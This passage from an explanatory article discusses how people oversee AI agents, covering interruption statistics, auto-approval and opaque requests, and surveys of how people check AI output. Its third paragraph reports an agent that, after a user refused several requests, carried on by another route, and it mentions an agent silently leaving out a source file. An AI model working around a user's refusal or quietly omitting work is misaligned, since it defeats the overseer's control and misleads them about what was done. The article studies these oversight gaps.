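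Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible and may be a sensible use of limited attention. But the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't show how many errors users caught. Users also need a visible sign of trouble to step in, so the developer whose agent silently leaves out a source file has no reason to interrupt.

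Many users give up reviewing because the requests aren't worth reading. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request lacked information the user needed. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Telling users to be careful won't help with such a request, but they could learn to open the script first.

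Refusing doesn't always work either. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several of an agent's requests, but the agent kept going by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. According to the same study, repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or a need to get on with the work, so an employer shouldn't read it as a sign of growing trust. Reviewers also have more reason to stop objecting if they learn that their objections have little effect.

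### What people say about their checking

Surveys give a much more favorable picture than these records do. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. They asked respondents to describe in their own words whether, why and how they checked AI results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, and 13% said they always did.

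This is consistent with the low catch rates. Someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say "sometimes", and people may check an answer about their health but approve a routine command without reading it. The survey also sampled the public, not professional reviewers. But people may want to appear careful, particularly when asked how they check. An employer who relied on such a survey would probably overestimate how much people check.

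Only 25% mentioned comparing the result with another source, which can reveal a subtle error. Others may have done so without saying it, but some described reading the answer through and looking further if something seemed off. About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this approach fails when all the errors in an output are hard to spot.

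Respondents disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes, which most of them already knew. They preferred reminders to verify results, and some asked for quick and easy ways to do so. That request fits the Duolingo result, where the instructions that helped proctors specified what evidence to find. Other respondents had stopped checking, including one who said they had come to trust the AI more after using it for a long time.
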